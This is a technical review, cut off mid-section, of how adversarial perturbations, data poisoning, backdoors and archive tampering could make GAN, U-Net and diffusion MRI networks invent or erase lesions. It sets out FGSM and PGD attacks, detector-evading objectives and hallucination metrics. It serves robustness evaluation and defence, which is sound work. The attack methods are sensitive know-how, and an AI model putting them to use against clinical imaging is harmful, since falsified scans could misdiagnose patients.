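# Robustness of GAN-Based MRI Synthesis and Reconstruction to Adversarial Inputs

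## How MRI images are reconstructed and synthesised, and where an attacker could intervene

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) produces detailed pictures of soft tissue such as brain, muscle and cartilage without X-rays, but it is slow. An examination can easily exceed 30 minutes (Zbontar, Knoll and colleagues, 2018, *fastMRI*). Some neural networks shorten the scan by computing an image from fewer measurements than a scanner normally needs. Others predict one kind of scan from another, which can spare the patient the second scan. Many of these networks are generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator network produces images and a discriminator network scores images as real or generated. Training sets the two against each other until the generated images look real.

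In both reconstruction and synthesis, the network fills in image content that the scanner did not record, and it can fill it in wrongly. Researchers call the error a hallucination when the output shows a realistic structure that the patient does not have, or omits one that the patient has. Hallucinations happen by accident, but adversarial robustness concerns whether someone could cause them deliberately, with a change to the network's input or training data that is too small to notice.

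### From k-space to image

During a scan, magnetic fields make the tissue emit radio signals, which a receiver coil picks up. Each recorded number gives the strength and offset of one spatial frequency in the image, which is a pattern of stripes with a particular width and direction. Together these numbers make up k-space. Values near its centre carry broad shapes and overall brightness, and values further out carry edges and fine detail. If k-space is complete, an inverse Fourier transform gives the image directly, with some noise.

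Scan time depends on the number of k-space samples, so a faster scan collects fewer of them. The scanner can stop at a lower maximum frequency, which lowers the resolution, or it can skip samples within the full range. Skipping samples keeps the resolution but produces overlapping, shifted copies of the anatomy (aliasing), which reconstruction has to remove.

The usual description of all this is a linear equation, the forward model:

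$$y = Ax + e$$

Here $x$ is the image as a list of pixel values, $y$ the measurements, $e$ the noise, and $A$ a matrix that applies the Fourier transform and then drops the skipped samples. For one coil, an image of 256 × 256 pixels and a scan that keeps a quarter of k-space, $A$ has 65,536 columns and only 16,384 rows. The image can therefore change in 49,152 independent directions without changing the measurements, because $Av = 0$ for each such direction $v$. Any part of a lesion that lies along those directions has to come from a source other than the scanner.

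Classical methods take it from a general assumption about images. As Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction*, set out, they look for the image that minimises

$$\|Ax - y\|^2 + \lambda \mathcal{R}(x)$$

The first term penalises images that disagree with the measurements. The second, the regulariser, penalises implausible images. In compressed sensing, the best-known method of this kind, an image counts as plausible if a few wavelet coefficients can describe it. Neural networks replace that hand-written rule with knowledge learned from thousands of earlier scans.

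Most modern scanners have several coils, which makes reconstruction somewhat easier than in the single-coil case. Each coil is more sensitive to some regions than to others, and together their measurements can outnumber the pixels, in which case plain least squares works in theory. In practice, the coils' sensitivities overlap and the inversion amplifies noise, which is why Zbontar and colleagues put clinical acceleration with several coils at a factor of two to three in 2018. With many coils, the directions that a single coil could not measure are measured only weakly. This also matters for attacks, because an unregularised inversion magnifies any small change in $y$ along a weakly measured direction, whether deliberate or not.

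### Three tasks

Reconstruction starts from k-space, and its output has a clear standard of correctness, namely the image that a complete scan would have given.

Image translation starts from a finished image. T1-weighted brain images show the boundary between grey and white matter clearly, while T2-weighted images highlight fluid. Dar, Yurt and colleagues (2018), in *Image Synthesis in Multi-Contrast MRI with Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained GANs to predict one from the other, for examinations in which time ran out or noise spoiled one of the scans. Predicting a synthetic CT from MRI, for example to plan radiotherapy, is the same task. The scanner has recorded nothing in the target contrast, so there is no measurement to check the output against. The network relies only on the source image and what it has learned about how the two contrasts usually correspond.

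Generation produces scans of patients who do not exist, typically from random numbers, for example to enlarge a training set. A translation network cannot do this. Kiani Kalejahi, Danishvar and Rajabi (2026) point out in *GAN-Based Cross-Modality Brain MRI Synthesis* that their network needs a real T1 image to produce a T2 image and adds no new anatomy. A generated scan has no patient whose anatomy it could misstate, but it becomes dangerous when someone files it under a real person's name or secretly adds it to training data.

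### What a GAN optimises

The standard recipe for paired images, known as pix2pix, comes from Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*. Write $s$ for the source image and $t$ for the true target image of the same anatomy. The generator $G$ turns $s$ into a prediction $G(s)$. The discriminator $D$ receives the source together with either the true target or the prediction, and returns a number between 0 and 1, high for "real". The GAN is "conditional" because both networks receive the source. Leaving out a random-noise input that the generator in practice learned to ignore, the adversarial loss is

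$$\mathcal{L}_{cGAN}(G,D) = \mathbb{E}_{s,t}[\log D(s,t)] + \mathbb{E}_{s}[\log(1 - D(s,G(s)))]$$

and the full objective adds a pixel loss:

$$G^* = \arg\min_G \max_D \; \mathcal{L}_{cGAN}(G,D) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{s,t}\|t - G(s)\|_1$$

Training alternates between improving $D$ and improving $G$. The pixel loss is the mean absolute difference between the prediction and the ground truth, and it is weighted heavily, with $\lambda = 100$.

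Isola and colleagues also tested versions of the objective with parts removed, using street scenes and building façades rather than medical images. The pixel loss alone gave blurry outputs, while the adversarial loss alone gave sharp outputs with artefacts. When they removed the pixel loss and also stopped giving the discriminator the source image, the generator produced nearly the same picture for every input. Realism and fidelity therefore come from different parts of the objective, since a discriminator that does not receive the source cannot penalise a realistic image for failing to match it.

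Paired scans in exact alignment are scarce. CycleGAN, which Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, introduced, needs only a pile of source images and a pile of target images. It trains a second generator $F$ for the way back and gives each direction its own discriminator:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{GAN}(G,D_T) + \mathcal{L}_{GAN}(F,D_S) + \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_s\|F(G(s)) - s\|_1 + \mathbb{E}_t\|G(F(t)) - t\|_1\right)$$

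The discriminator $D_T$ classifies whether an image belongs to the target set, and $D_S$ does the same for the source set. The bracketed term is the cycle-consistency loss, which penalises any change in an image after it is translated to the other set and back. This loss is needed because, with the adversarial losses alone, a large enough network could map the source images to any random permutation of the target images and still match their distribution.

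Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues credit the cycle term with partly limiting invented structures, because the translation must be reversible. But a reversible translation can still be wrong. For example, $G$ could turn healthy brains into brains with tumours and the reverse, and $F$ could undo the swap. If the training set held matching numbers of each, both discriminators would receive realistic images in the right proportions and every cycle would close, so the formula does not rule this out. It is unlikely in practice because networks of this type more easily learn to keep structures where they are.

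Dar and colleagues applied both objectives to MRI, using the pixel loss for aligned scans and the cycle loss for unaligned ones. They call the cycle version "cGAN", which elsewhere means any conditional GAN. Their data came from two groups of mostly healthy people, numbering 66 and 30, and from 28 patients with visible lesions. They too found that the generator ignored random noise, so they left it out. The same input therefore always gives the same output, so an attacker can test an attack on a copy of the model and know exactly what the hospital's copy will produce.

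### U-Nets, unrolled networks and diffusion models

Much of the attack literature concerns networks that are not GANs, so the differences matter.

A U-Net is a network architecture whose first half shrinks the image step by step to capture context and whose second half enlarges it again, while skip connections copy fine detail from the first half to the second. "GAN" describes how a network is trained, not its architecture, so a GAN's generator can be a U-Net, as it is in pix2pix. When MRI papers contrast the two, "U-Net" normally means one trained without a discriminator, on pixel error or a similar score.

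An unrolled network builds the forward model into its layers. The End-to-End Variational Network, or E2E-VarNet, which Sriram, Zbontar and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Variational Networks for Accelerated MRI Reconstruction*, designed, repeats one update twelve times:

$$k^{(j+1)} = k^{(j)} - \eta_j M\left(k^{(j)} - \tilde{k}\right) + R\left(k^{(j)}\right)$$

Here $k^{(j)}$ is the current estimate of the full k-space, $\tilde{k}$ is the measured data, $M$ is a mask that keeps only the sampled positions, and $\eta_j$ is a learned step size. The middle term, the data-consistency step, pulls the estimate back towards the measurements. The refinement $R$ converts k-space to an image, applies a U-Net and converts the result back to k-space. The network has about 30 million parameters and no discriminator.

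The data-consistency step limits how far the network can depart from the measurements at the sampled positions, but it offers no protection if an attacker has altered those measurements, because it pulls the reconstruction towards the altered data. E2E-VarNet also uses another small network to estimate each coil's sensitivity from the central lines of k-space, so a change to those lines enters the computation both as measured data and through the sensitivity estimates.

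Training a diffusion model involves adding noise to clean images in many small steps and teaching a network to reverse them. The trained model then starts from pure noise and gradually removes it to produce an image. For reconstruction, as Heckel and colleagues describe, each denoising step is combined with a correction towards the measured k-space. The model is trained on complete scans alone, and the forward model is used only during reconstruction. A GAN generator needs one pass, whereas a diffusion model needs hundreds and normally gives a slightly different output on each run.

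GANs have also been used for reconstruction. The review describes two early designs. DAGAN combined an adversarial loss with a perceptual loss. A generator's output may not match the acquired data, so Mardani and colleagues placed a projection layer between the generator and discriminator to force agreement.

The methods used to attack a U-Net also work on a GAN, because a hospital that runs a trained GAN runs only the generator, which is an ordinary differentiable network, often a U-Net. The success rate may differ, because training with an adversarial loss produces different weights, and the weights determine which small changes to the input have large effects.

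### Where GANs stand in 2026

GANs were not among the leading methods for reconstruction even before 2025. The best methods in the 2020 fastMRI challenge were all networks trained end to end on pairs of measurements and images, and in 2024 Heckel and colleagues counted unrolled networks among the best performers.

The most direct recent comparison of translation models is by Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues, from March 2026. They trained four kinds of model to predict T2-weighted from T1-weighted slices in the BraTS 2019 brain-tumour collection and scored the outputs by SSIM, a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical images. A diffusion model scored highest, at 0.93 to 0.95. CycleGAN trained on paired slices scored 0.90 to 0.92, and a GAN with transformer layers, which relate distant parts of an image, scored 0.86 to 0.89. CycleGAN trained on unpaired slices scored 0.82 to 0.85 and occasionally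 smoothed over subtle lesions. CycleGAN was faster than the diffusion model, taking under 50 milliseconds per slice, whereas the diffusion model needed 200 to 400 denoising steps.

One dataset is not enough to rank these models. The paired and unpaired versions of CycleGAN also used the same losses, none of which compares a synthetic T2 slice with its real partner, so it is unclear why pairing helped so much. The study also left out pix2pix, the usual choice for paired data. Still, the results broadly fit the literature it reviews, in which diffusion models have led on image quality since about 2022, while GANs remain attractive where speed and modest hardware requirements matter. GANs are no longer the default, but they are still used, so their robustness matters in practice.

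### Adversarial inputs

The word "adversarial" has two meanings here. In a GAN it refers to the contest between generator and discriminator, which both belong to the developer, while in security it refers to an attacker. In 2017 Zhu and colleagues used "adversarial training" to mean training a GAN, while *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) used "adversarial loss" to mean the worst error that an attacker can provoke. It is clearer to do the reverse, reserving "adversarial loss" for the discriminator's contribution and "adversarial training" for training on perturbed inputs so that a model resists them. Ordinary GAN training involves no perturbed inputs, so the word "adversarial" in its name is no reason to expect robustness.

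An adversarial input is an ordinary input $u$, either k-space data or an image, plus a perturbation $\delta$ that makes the output wrong and whose size stays within a budget $\varepsilon$. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives this definition for diagnostic networks, where "wrong" means that the predicted label changes. A network that outputs an image has no label to change, so the attacker instead chooses a quantity $J$ to increase. In an untargeted attack, $J$ is the distance between the output and the correct image. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a false image, such as the same brain with a tumour added, and $J$ increases as the output approaches that image.

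The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), takes a single step:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_u J(u)\right)$$

The gradient gives, for every input value, the rate at which $J$ rises when that value rises. FGSM keeps only the signs and moves every value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$:

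$$u^{(j+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(u^{(j)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_u J(u^{(j)})\right)\right)$$

After each step, $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ clips every value back to within $\varepsilon$ of the original, and the attacker recomputes the gradient for the next step. When the output is an image and the attacker measures squared error from the network's own clean output, the gradient at the original input is exactly zero, so the attack has to start from a random point within $\varepsilon$ of it.

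Both formulas need the gradient, and therefore the model's weights, so they are white-box attacks. A black-box attacker, who has no access to the weights, can estimate the gradient from many queries, or compute the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it works on the real one.

Why should tiny changes matter at all? Consider one output pixel that is a weighted sum of the 65,536 pixels of a 256 × 256 input, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker may change each input pixel by at most 0.01. If every change has the same sign as its weight, all the contributions add up:

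$$65{,}536 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 \approx 6.6$$

On a brightness scale from 0 to 1 that is more than six times the full range. Now give the changes random signs. Most contributions cancel, and what remains is typically

$$\sqrt{65{,}536} \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 256 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.026$$

The two perturbations are the same size, both at each pixel and in total, but their effects differ by a factor of 256, the square root of the number of pixels. A network can therefore pass any number of tests with random noise and still be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

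This is the "linear explanation" of adversarial examples, which *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described as generally accepted at the time. It simplifies real networks, which do not weigh every pixel equally and are linear only in patches. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption on real networks and found that an input and its FGSM version do not lie in the same linear patch. The networks were also more non-linear along the attack direction than along random ones. These findings undercut linearity as the full explanation and give a reason to recompute the gradient at every step, as PGD does. The simplified account still shows why a perturbation's direction can matter more than its size, since coordinated pixel changes add up while uncoordinated ones tend to cancel.

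### Four points of intervention

An attacker can alter the measurements, the input image, the training data or the finished image. These call for quite different kinds of access.

Most hospitals keep the raw measurements only briefly. For the 20,000 examinations that fastMRI supplies as ordinary image files, the raw data no longer existed. An attacker who wants to alter k-space must therefore act during the examination, either by interfering with the radio signal or by controlling software on the scanner or the reconstruction computer. PGD requires the patient's data before it can start, so the attacker must either compute the perturbation very quickly or prepare one in advance that works on many patients. A white-box attack also requires the weights of the reconstruction network, which is usually proprietary to the manufacturer. Anyone with that much control over the scanner may have simpler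 ways to do harm, so perturbing the measurements is perhaps most useful as a test of how badly a reconstruction can fail.

The input image of a translation network is easier to reach. It is a file stored in the hospital's image archive or sent between computers, and an attacker with write access can alter it without time pressure. The attacker still needs the model or a good substitute. The altered source scan can look normal to a radiologist, with the damage appearing only in the synthetic image.

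An attacker who targets the training data needs access much earlier than one who alters a patient's scan, but needs no access to the scan itself. In this attack, called poisoning, the attacker contributes or edits images before training, perhaps as one hospital among several in federated learning, where sites share model updates but not their data. The attacker does not need access to the final weights, but does need enough influence over the data to change them. Every copy of the model then carries the fault. If the fault is a backdoor, which stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears, someone must also get the trigger into a later input. Unpaired training sets are harder to inspect because a suspicious target image has no partner scan to compare it with.

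An attacker who alters the finished image needs no knowledge of the reconstruction or translation network, and making that network more robust does not prevent the attack. The attacker needs write access to the archive or the network connection and a way to make the edit convincing. A GAN or diffusion model can be used to add or remove a tumour. If a person reads the scan, the budget $\varepsilon$ no longer applies, because the change can be large as long as the reader believes it. If a diagnostic network processes the scan instead, the finished image is that network's input, and small perturbations are again a threat.

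## How robustness is measured

A robustness test needs a rule for choosing the perturbation and a score for the damage to the output. The usual scores average over the whole image, so a tumour can disappear from a scan while the score hardly changes.

### Scores for a whole image

Write $t$ for the reference image, normally from a complete scan, $\hat{t}$ for the network's output and $n$ for the number of pixels. The mean absolute error (MAE) and the mean squared error (MSE) are

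$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |\hat{t}_i - t_i| \qquad \mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\hat{t}_i - t_i)^2$$

Squaring gives large errors more weight. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the mean squared error in decibels, relative to the brightness range $L$:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{L^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

Higher is better, and each extra 10 dB means a tenfold smaller squared error. The normalised root mean squared error (NRMSE) compares the error with the reference image itself:

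$$\mathrm{NRMSE} = \frac{\|\hat{t} - t\|_2}{\|t\|_2}$$

Some papers divide by the brightness range instead, which gives different numbers.

None of these scores depends on where the errors are, so the same pixel errors count equally in the scalp and the brainstem. In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, a systematic review of 263 studies, Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026) add that squaring the errors discards their sign, so inventing a lesion changes the score exactly as much as erasing one.

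The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the two images window by window, using the mean $\mu$, the variance $\sigma^2$ and the covariance $\sigma_{t\hat{t}}$ of the pixels in each window, and then averages over all windows:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_t\mu_{\hat{t}} + C_1)(2\sigma_{t\hat{t}} + C_2)}{(\mu_t^2 + \mu_{\hat{t}}^2 + C_1)(\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_{\hat{t}}^2 + C_2)}$$

The constants $C_1 = (K_1L)^2$ and $C_2 = (K_2L)^2$ keep the division stable in dark or flat windows. They also make SSIM depend on $L$, as PSNR does, and papers choose $L$ differently. *Physics-based simulation unlocks scaling laws for generalizable MRI reconstruction* (2026) sets $L$ to the brightest value in the whole 3D scan. If that is twice the brightest value in a particular slice, the slice's PSNR is 6 dB higher than with a per-slice $L$.

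The Dice coefficient compares two outlines, for example a tumour as a segmentation model marks it in the output ($P$) and in the reference ($Q$):

$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2|P \cap Q|}{|P| + |Q|}$$

The Dice score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Changes inside the outline affect it only if they move the outline. The same boundary error lowers the score more for small structures. If the outline of a 10 × 10 pixel lesion shifts sideways by one pixel, Dice falls to 0.9, whereas for a 100 × 100 pixel lesion it falls only to 0.99.

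### An erased lesion

Take an image of 256 × 256 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. Suppose that a network reproduces it perfectly except for one 10 × 10 lesion, 0.3 brighter than its surroundings, which it erases. A hundred pixels are then wrong by 0.3:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{100 \times 0.3^2}{65{,}536} \approx 0.000137 \qquad \mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{0.000137} \approx 38.6\ \mathrm{dB}$$

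Adding faint random noise to the whole image, with a standard deviation of 0.012, gives the same PSNR as removing the lesion, but would hardly affect a radiologist's reading. Two other common scores are higher for the image without the lesion than for the noisy one.

| Score | Lesion erased | Faint noise everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0.000137 | 0.000137 |
| PSNR | 38.6 dB | 38.6 dB |
| MAE (lower is better) | 0.0005 | 0.009 |
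| SSIM (higher is better) | 0.996 or more | about 0.87 in flat areas |
| PSNR inside the lesion only | 10.5 dB | 38.6 dB |

The SSIM values are for windows of 7 × 7 pixels and the usual $K_2 = 0.03$. The noise affects all 62,500 windows, but only 256 of them overlap the lesion. Even if those 256 all scored 0, the average would drop by only 0.004.

Real reconstructions also contain other errors, so erasing the lesion adds little to the total. Erasing this lesion from an image that otherwise scores 30 dB lowers the score to about 29.4 dB. The lesion's share of the error is even smaller over a full 3D scan. Mai and colleagues calculate that erasing a lacunar infarct (a small, deep stroke) of 100 mm³ changes the scan's PSNR by about 0.03 dB. Such an error can therefore go unnoticed, but their calculation does not show how often reconstruction networks make it.

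These scores match radiologists' opinions only roughly. In *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (2020), radiologists generally ranked the entries with the best SSIM highest, but the two rankings differed where SSIM scores were close. According to *Agreement of Image Quality Metrics with Radiological Evaluation* (2024), SSIM failed to detect hallucinations by many top-performing models. *Accelerated MRI with Un-trained Neural Networks* (2020) describes work by Mason and colleagues, who compared several metrics with five radiologists' ratings and found PSNR and SSIM among the weakest matches.

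*HalluGen* (2025) provides more recent evidence of this. It compared hallucinated outputs of diffusion models with slightly blurred images whose content was correct. On brain-tumour scans, the hallucinated images scored better on PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS (a similarity score that uses a neural network's features). Few studies check for this problem. Mai and colleagues found only 18 studies, out of 263, that recorded both a fidelity score and a reader's assessment on the same data, although they treat the count as a lower bound.

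### Random noise and the worst case

Let $x$ now stand for whatever the network $G$ receives, k-space data or an image. A test with random noise $\eta$ estimates an average, while an adversarial test looks for a maximum within the budget $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\,\|G(x+\eta) - G(x)\| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \|G(x+\delta) - G(x)\|$$

Dividing the change in the output by the change in the input gives the amplification ratio:

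$$\frac{\|G(x+\delta) - G(x)\|}{\|\delta\|}$$

For very small perturbations the network is almost linear, so $G(x+\delta) - G(x) \approx J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ holds the rate at which each output pixel changes with each input value. $J$ stretches some input directions more than others, and its singular values are the stretch factors. The largest singular value is the worst-case ratio of output change to input change when both are measured in the Euclidean norm. Random noise spreads evenly over all directions, so its ratio is close to the root mean square of all the singular values.

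For example, suppose that a translation network with 65,536 input and output pixels stretches one direction 100-fold and leaves the length of all the others unchanged. The ratio for random noise is

$$\sqrt{\frac{100^2 + 65{,}535}{65{,}536}} \approx 1.07$$

An attacker who finds the one bad direction gets 100.

*On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) takes a related quantity, the stability constant, from the theory of inverse problems. This is a number $\alpha$ such that any two measurement vectors give reconstructions at most $\alpha$ times as far apart as the measurements. An attack can show only that $\alpha$ is at least as large as the ratio of these distances it reached, so a failed attack does not show that $\alpha$ is small.

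A low ratio is not always good. A network that returns the same brain image for every patient has a ratio of zero. An accurate network cannot reach zero, because it must produce different images for two different patients even when their measurements are nearly identical. The ratio is also measured from the network's own output on the clean input, so a hallucination already in that output does not raise it. The ratio therefore needs to be reported with the error on clean inputs, measured against the reference.

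### Measures that look for clinical harm

The simplest way to avoid averaging over the whole image is to compute the error inside the lesion alone, as in the last row of the table. However, someone has to mark the lesion first, and the score does not cover false lesions that the network adds elsewhere.

A tester can instead run a segmentation or diagnosis model on the output. If the lesion is missing from the output, a good segmentation model marks nothing and Dice falls to 0. But the test now involves two networks, so a perturbation may pass harmlessly through the reconstruction and cause an error only in the second network. The second network may also draw a normal outline around tissue that the first has distorted.

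Medical physicists have an older version of this idea, the model observer, an algorithm that stands in for a reader on one specified task, such as finding a faint disc in a given background. None of the 263 studies that Mai and colleagues reviewed used one. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) explain in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* that a model observer would not be enough anyway, because the tester has to specify the signal in advance and hallucinations are unpredictable.

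#### Hallucination maps

For reconstruction, the forward model $A$ separates what the scanner measured from what the network added. Bhadra and colleagues split an image with the pseudoinverse $A^+$, which for a single coil fills the skipped k-space positions with zeros and applies the inverse Fourier transform. The part $A^+A\hat{t}$ is what the measurements can determine, and the rest lies in the null space, the directions that leave the measurements unchanged. They then define two maps:

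$$h_{meas} = A^+A\hat{t} - A^+y \qquad h_{null} = (I - A^+A)(\hat{t} - t)$$

The null-space map leaves out pixels where the output has no null-space component. (When small singular values would amplify noise, the method truncates $A^+$ and treats the weakly measured directions as part of the null space.)

One study tested null-space maps on simulated single-coil brain scans that sampled a third of k-space, reconstructed by a U-Net and by two methods that need no training data. In the regions that the maps highlighted, the U-Net's median SSIM was 0.84 on adult scans like those it had trained on, against 0.71 and 0.73 for the other methods. On children's scans from a different study, the U-Net's median fell to 0.75, against 0.73 and 0.76, so its advantage nearly vanished. The experiment did not test a GAN or adversarial inputs.

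The null-space map requires the true image, so it works in a laboratory but not on a new patient. The measurement map does not require the true image, but like the data-consistency step of an unrolled network, it offers no protection if an attacker has altered $y$. Neither map applies to image translation.

#### Hallucination indices

Tivnan, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Index*, object that a network can also hallucinate within the measured part. A denoiser that receives a complete but noisy scan has no null space to fill, yet it can still turn noise into structure. Their index compares the distribution $p$ of outputs for one true image with a reference distribution $q$, which consists of the true image plus noise and so contains no hallucinations:

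$$H(p,q) = \sqrt{1 - \int \sqrt{p(\hat{t})\,q(\hat{t})}\,d\hat{t}}$$

The index is 0 if the distributions match and 1 if they do not overlap. In a test with diffusion models on electron-microscope images, more denoising steps lowered the mean squared error but raised the index. A better average score can therefore come with more invented structure, though this test involved neither MRI nor GANs. The index is always 1 for a model that aims to produce noise-free images, which would include most GANs for MRI. *On hallucinations in AI-generated content for nuclear medicine imaging (the DREAM report)* (2025) recommends computing the index over small patches and concludes that a broadly applicable version still needs substantial research.

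#### Frequency correlation

The test by Kc and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration is easier to apply to a GAN because it needs only the output and a reference image. It cuts both images into matching patches and uses the Fourier transform of each patch to calculate the correlation between the pair at each spatial frequency. The correlation is normally high for coarse shapes and falls towards fine detail, where noise dominates. If it falls below a set level at too low a frequency, the test flags the patch as a possible hallucination. Experts' annotations or theoretical maps on a separate set of images determine this frequency threshold.

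Kc and colleagues tried the test on two GANs that sharpen low-resolution CT scans. For the first, which was trained on smooth images, the test flagged 3.7% of patches on smooth images and 6.5% on sharper ones. They attributed the rise to unfamiliar data. But the second GAN, which they describe as trained on sharp images, had a similar rise, from 4.2% to 7.5%, so sharp images may produce more flags regardless of the training data. All the test images came from one patient, and the test missed some visible hallucinations in individual slices. For MRI, they used a U-Net and tuned the test on one image until its flags overlapped with the maps of Bhadra and colleagues.

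#### Ratings by radiologists

Radiologists can rate the outputs. In *Physics-based simulation unlocks scaling laws for generalizable MRI reconstruction*, two radiologists scored each scan from 1 to 5 and labelled it diagnostic or non-diagnostic, without knowing the reconstruction method or acceleration. The top score required sharp structures and no detectable artefacts. A convincing false lesion could earn that score, so a quality rating alone is a poor test for hallucinations. To detect them, readers need the reference image or a question with a known answer, such as whether a tumour is present. Marking hallucinations is also hard, and two experts who did so on 50 images for *HalluGen* agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

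### Scores without a reference image

Generated scans of patients who do not exist have no reference image, so developers compare collections of generated images with collections of real ones. The best-known score, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares the mean and covariance of features that a network trained on photographs extracts from each collection. Deo, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics that Matter*, tested FID and many similar scores on brain MRI in two steps.

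They first made controlled changes to real scans, such as adding noise, blurring tumour borders, creating false contrast between grey and white matter, and duplicating images. For each change, they recorded both the scores and the performance of a segmentation model. Generated images have no correct outline to compare the segmentation with, so they trained another network to estimate the Dice coefficient from an image and its segmentation, and used that estimate throughout. They then repeated the measurements on tumour and blood vessel images from a GAN and a diffusion model, and on vessel images from a variational autoencoder.

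Blurring the tumour borders lowered the estimated Dice coefficient from 0.948 to 0.845, but almost none of the other scores changed. Some scores moved in the wrong direction. FID improved when the test set contained copies of training images, and also when the rarest type of vessel anatomy was missing.

Segmentation also missed some changes. When Deo and colleagues altered the contrast between grey and white matter in a physically implausible way, the segmentation-based estimate barely moved, from 0.907 to about 0.908, while FID and similar distances did change. So neither kind of measure could replace the other.

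On generated vessel images, the GAN reached an estimated Dice of 0.67, the autoencoder 0.86 and the diffusion model 0.91, even though the GAN did better than the autoencoder on several distance scores. On tumours, the GAN reached 0.56 and the diffusion model 0.78. These gaps are large, but the network that estimated Dice was trained on real images and may be less reliable on generated ones. Its estimates also did not fall steadily as Gaussian noise grew tenfold (0.804, 0.789 and 0.799). The study compared one pre-trained GAN per dataset and involved no attacker, so its GAN results concern image quality rather than robustness. The finding about blurred borders is more relevant here, because an attacker could make that kind of local change.

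### What a robustness score depends on

#### The attack

Every attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case error, so a weak attack can make a network look robust. A single gradient step may find only a small error where a hundred steps from several random starting points would find a large one. The result also depends on the attacker's goal, and a network that withstands an untargeted attack may fail against a targeted one, or the reverse. An untargeted attack may spread faint distortion over the whole image, whereas a targeted attack on one small spot may barely change the squared error.

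#### The budget

A value of $\varepsilon$ means little without the norm. The lesion in the earlier example, treated as a perturbation of an input image, has a Euclidean length of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.3^2} = 3$. With a Euclidean budget of 3, an attacker could delete the lesion from the input, and the network could not reasonably be expected to restore it. A limit of 0.01 per pixel makes this deletion impossible, although a perturbation that changes every pixel by 0.01 has a Euclidean length of 2.56, nearly as large. Testing several values of $\varepsilon$ shows whether the damage grows gradually or jumps.

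#### The units

*Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (Buğday, Saeys and Peck, 2026) allowed changes of at most 0.000001 to each k-space value. This limit cannot be judged without knowing the size of the k-space values. If a developer divides all inputs by 1,000 and adjusts the first layer to match, the network produces the same outputs, but its amplification ratio is 1,000 times higher. A single limit also allows larger relative changes at the edge of k-space than near the centre, where values are usually far larger. Dividing the size of the perturbation by the size of the clean input, $\|\delta\|/\|x\|$, removes the arbitrary scale, and comparing the perturbation with the scanner's noise gives its size a physical meaning.

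#### What the attacker knows about the defence

A defence that stops an old attack may fail against a new one built for it. Suppose that a hospital adds a detector that returns a high score $S(u)$ for suspicious inputs. An attacker who knows this no longer maximises only the damage $J(u)$, but

$$J(u) - c\,S(u)$$

where $c$ sets how much weight evading the detector gets. If the defence is a filter $F$ that cleans the input, the attacker computes gradients through the combination $G(F(u))$ and not through $G$ alone. If the defence adds randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs. Some defences only make the gradient useless, for example by rounding the input, and then a white-box attack fails although harmful perturbations still exist. A telltale sign is a black-box attack that succeeds where the white-box attack did not.

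Buğday and colleagues found that they could not use PSNR, NRMSE and SSIM to detect their attacked scans without a clean reference. They chose not to train a neural detector because they expected an attacker to adapt to it. They cited earlier failures, including those of ten detection methods that Carlini and Wagner bypassed in a 2017 paper. Testing a defence only against attackers who do not know about it is therefore weak evidence that it is robust.

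### What a study should report

For readers to interpret a robustness result for MRI, or compare it with another, a study should report at least:

- the type of model, how its developers trained it (including any adversarial loss), and its error on clean inputs
- the attack's goal, its number of steps and random starts, and what the attacker knows about the model
- the norm and several values of the budget, relative to the size of the input and to normal scanner noise
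- the effect of random noise of the same size on the same scans
- a measure of local or diagnostic harm as well as a whole-image score, with the number of patients and the worst cases, not only the mean
- for any defence, the result of an attack designed to defeat it, and how often the defence rejects or damages clean scans

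## Attacks on reconstruction from scanner data

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs*, tested six reconstruction networks, four for MRI and two for CT, for three kinds of failure: large artefacts caused by a perturbation too small to notice, the loss of a small but clearly visible detail such as a tumour, and worse images when the network is given extra measurements. Only the first test is an attack, but DAGAN, the one GAN in the group, did badly on the other two.

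### Searching for the worst perturbation

An attacker can alter the measurements themselves, or look for a change to the image and compute the measurements that it would produce. The search by Antun and colleagues does the latter. It looks for the image perturbation $r$ that maximises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|f(y+Ar)-p\|_2^2-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|r\|_2^2$$

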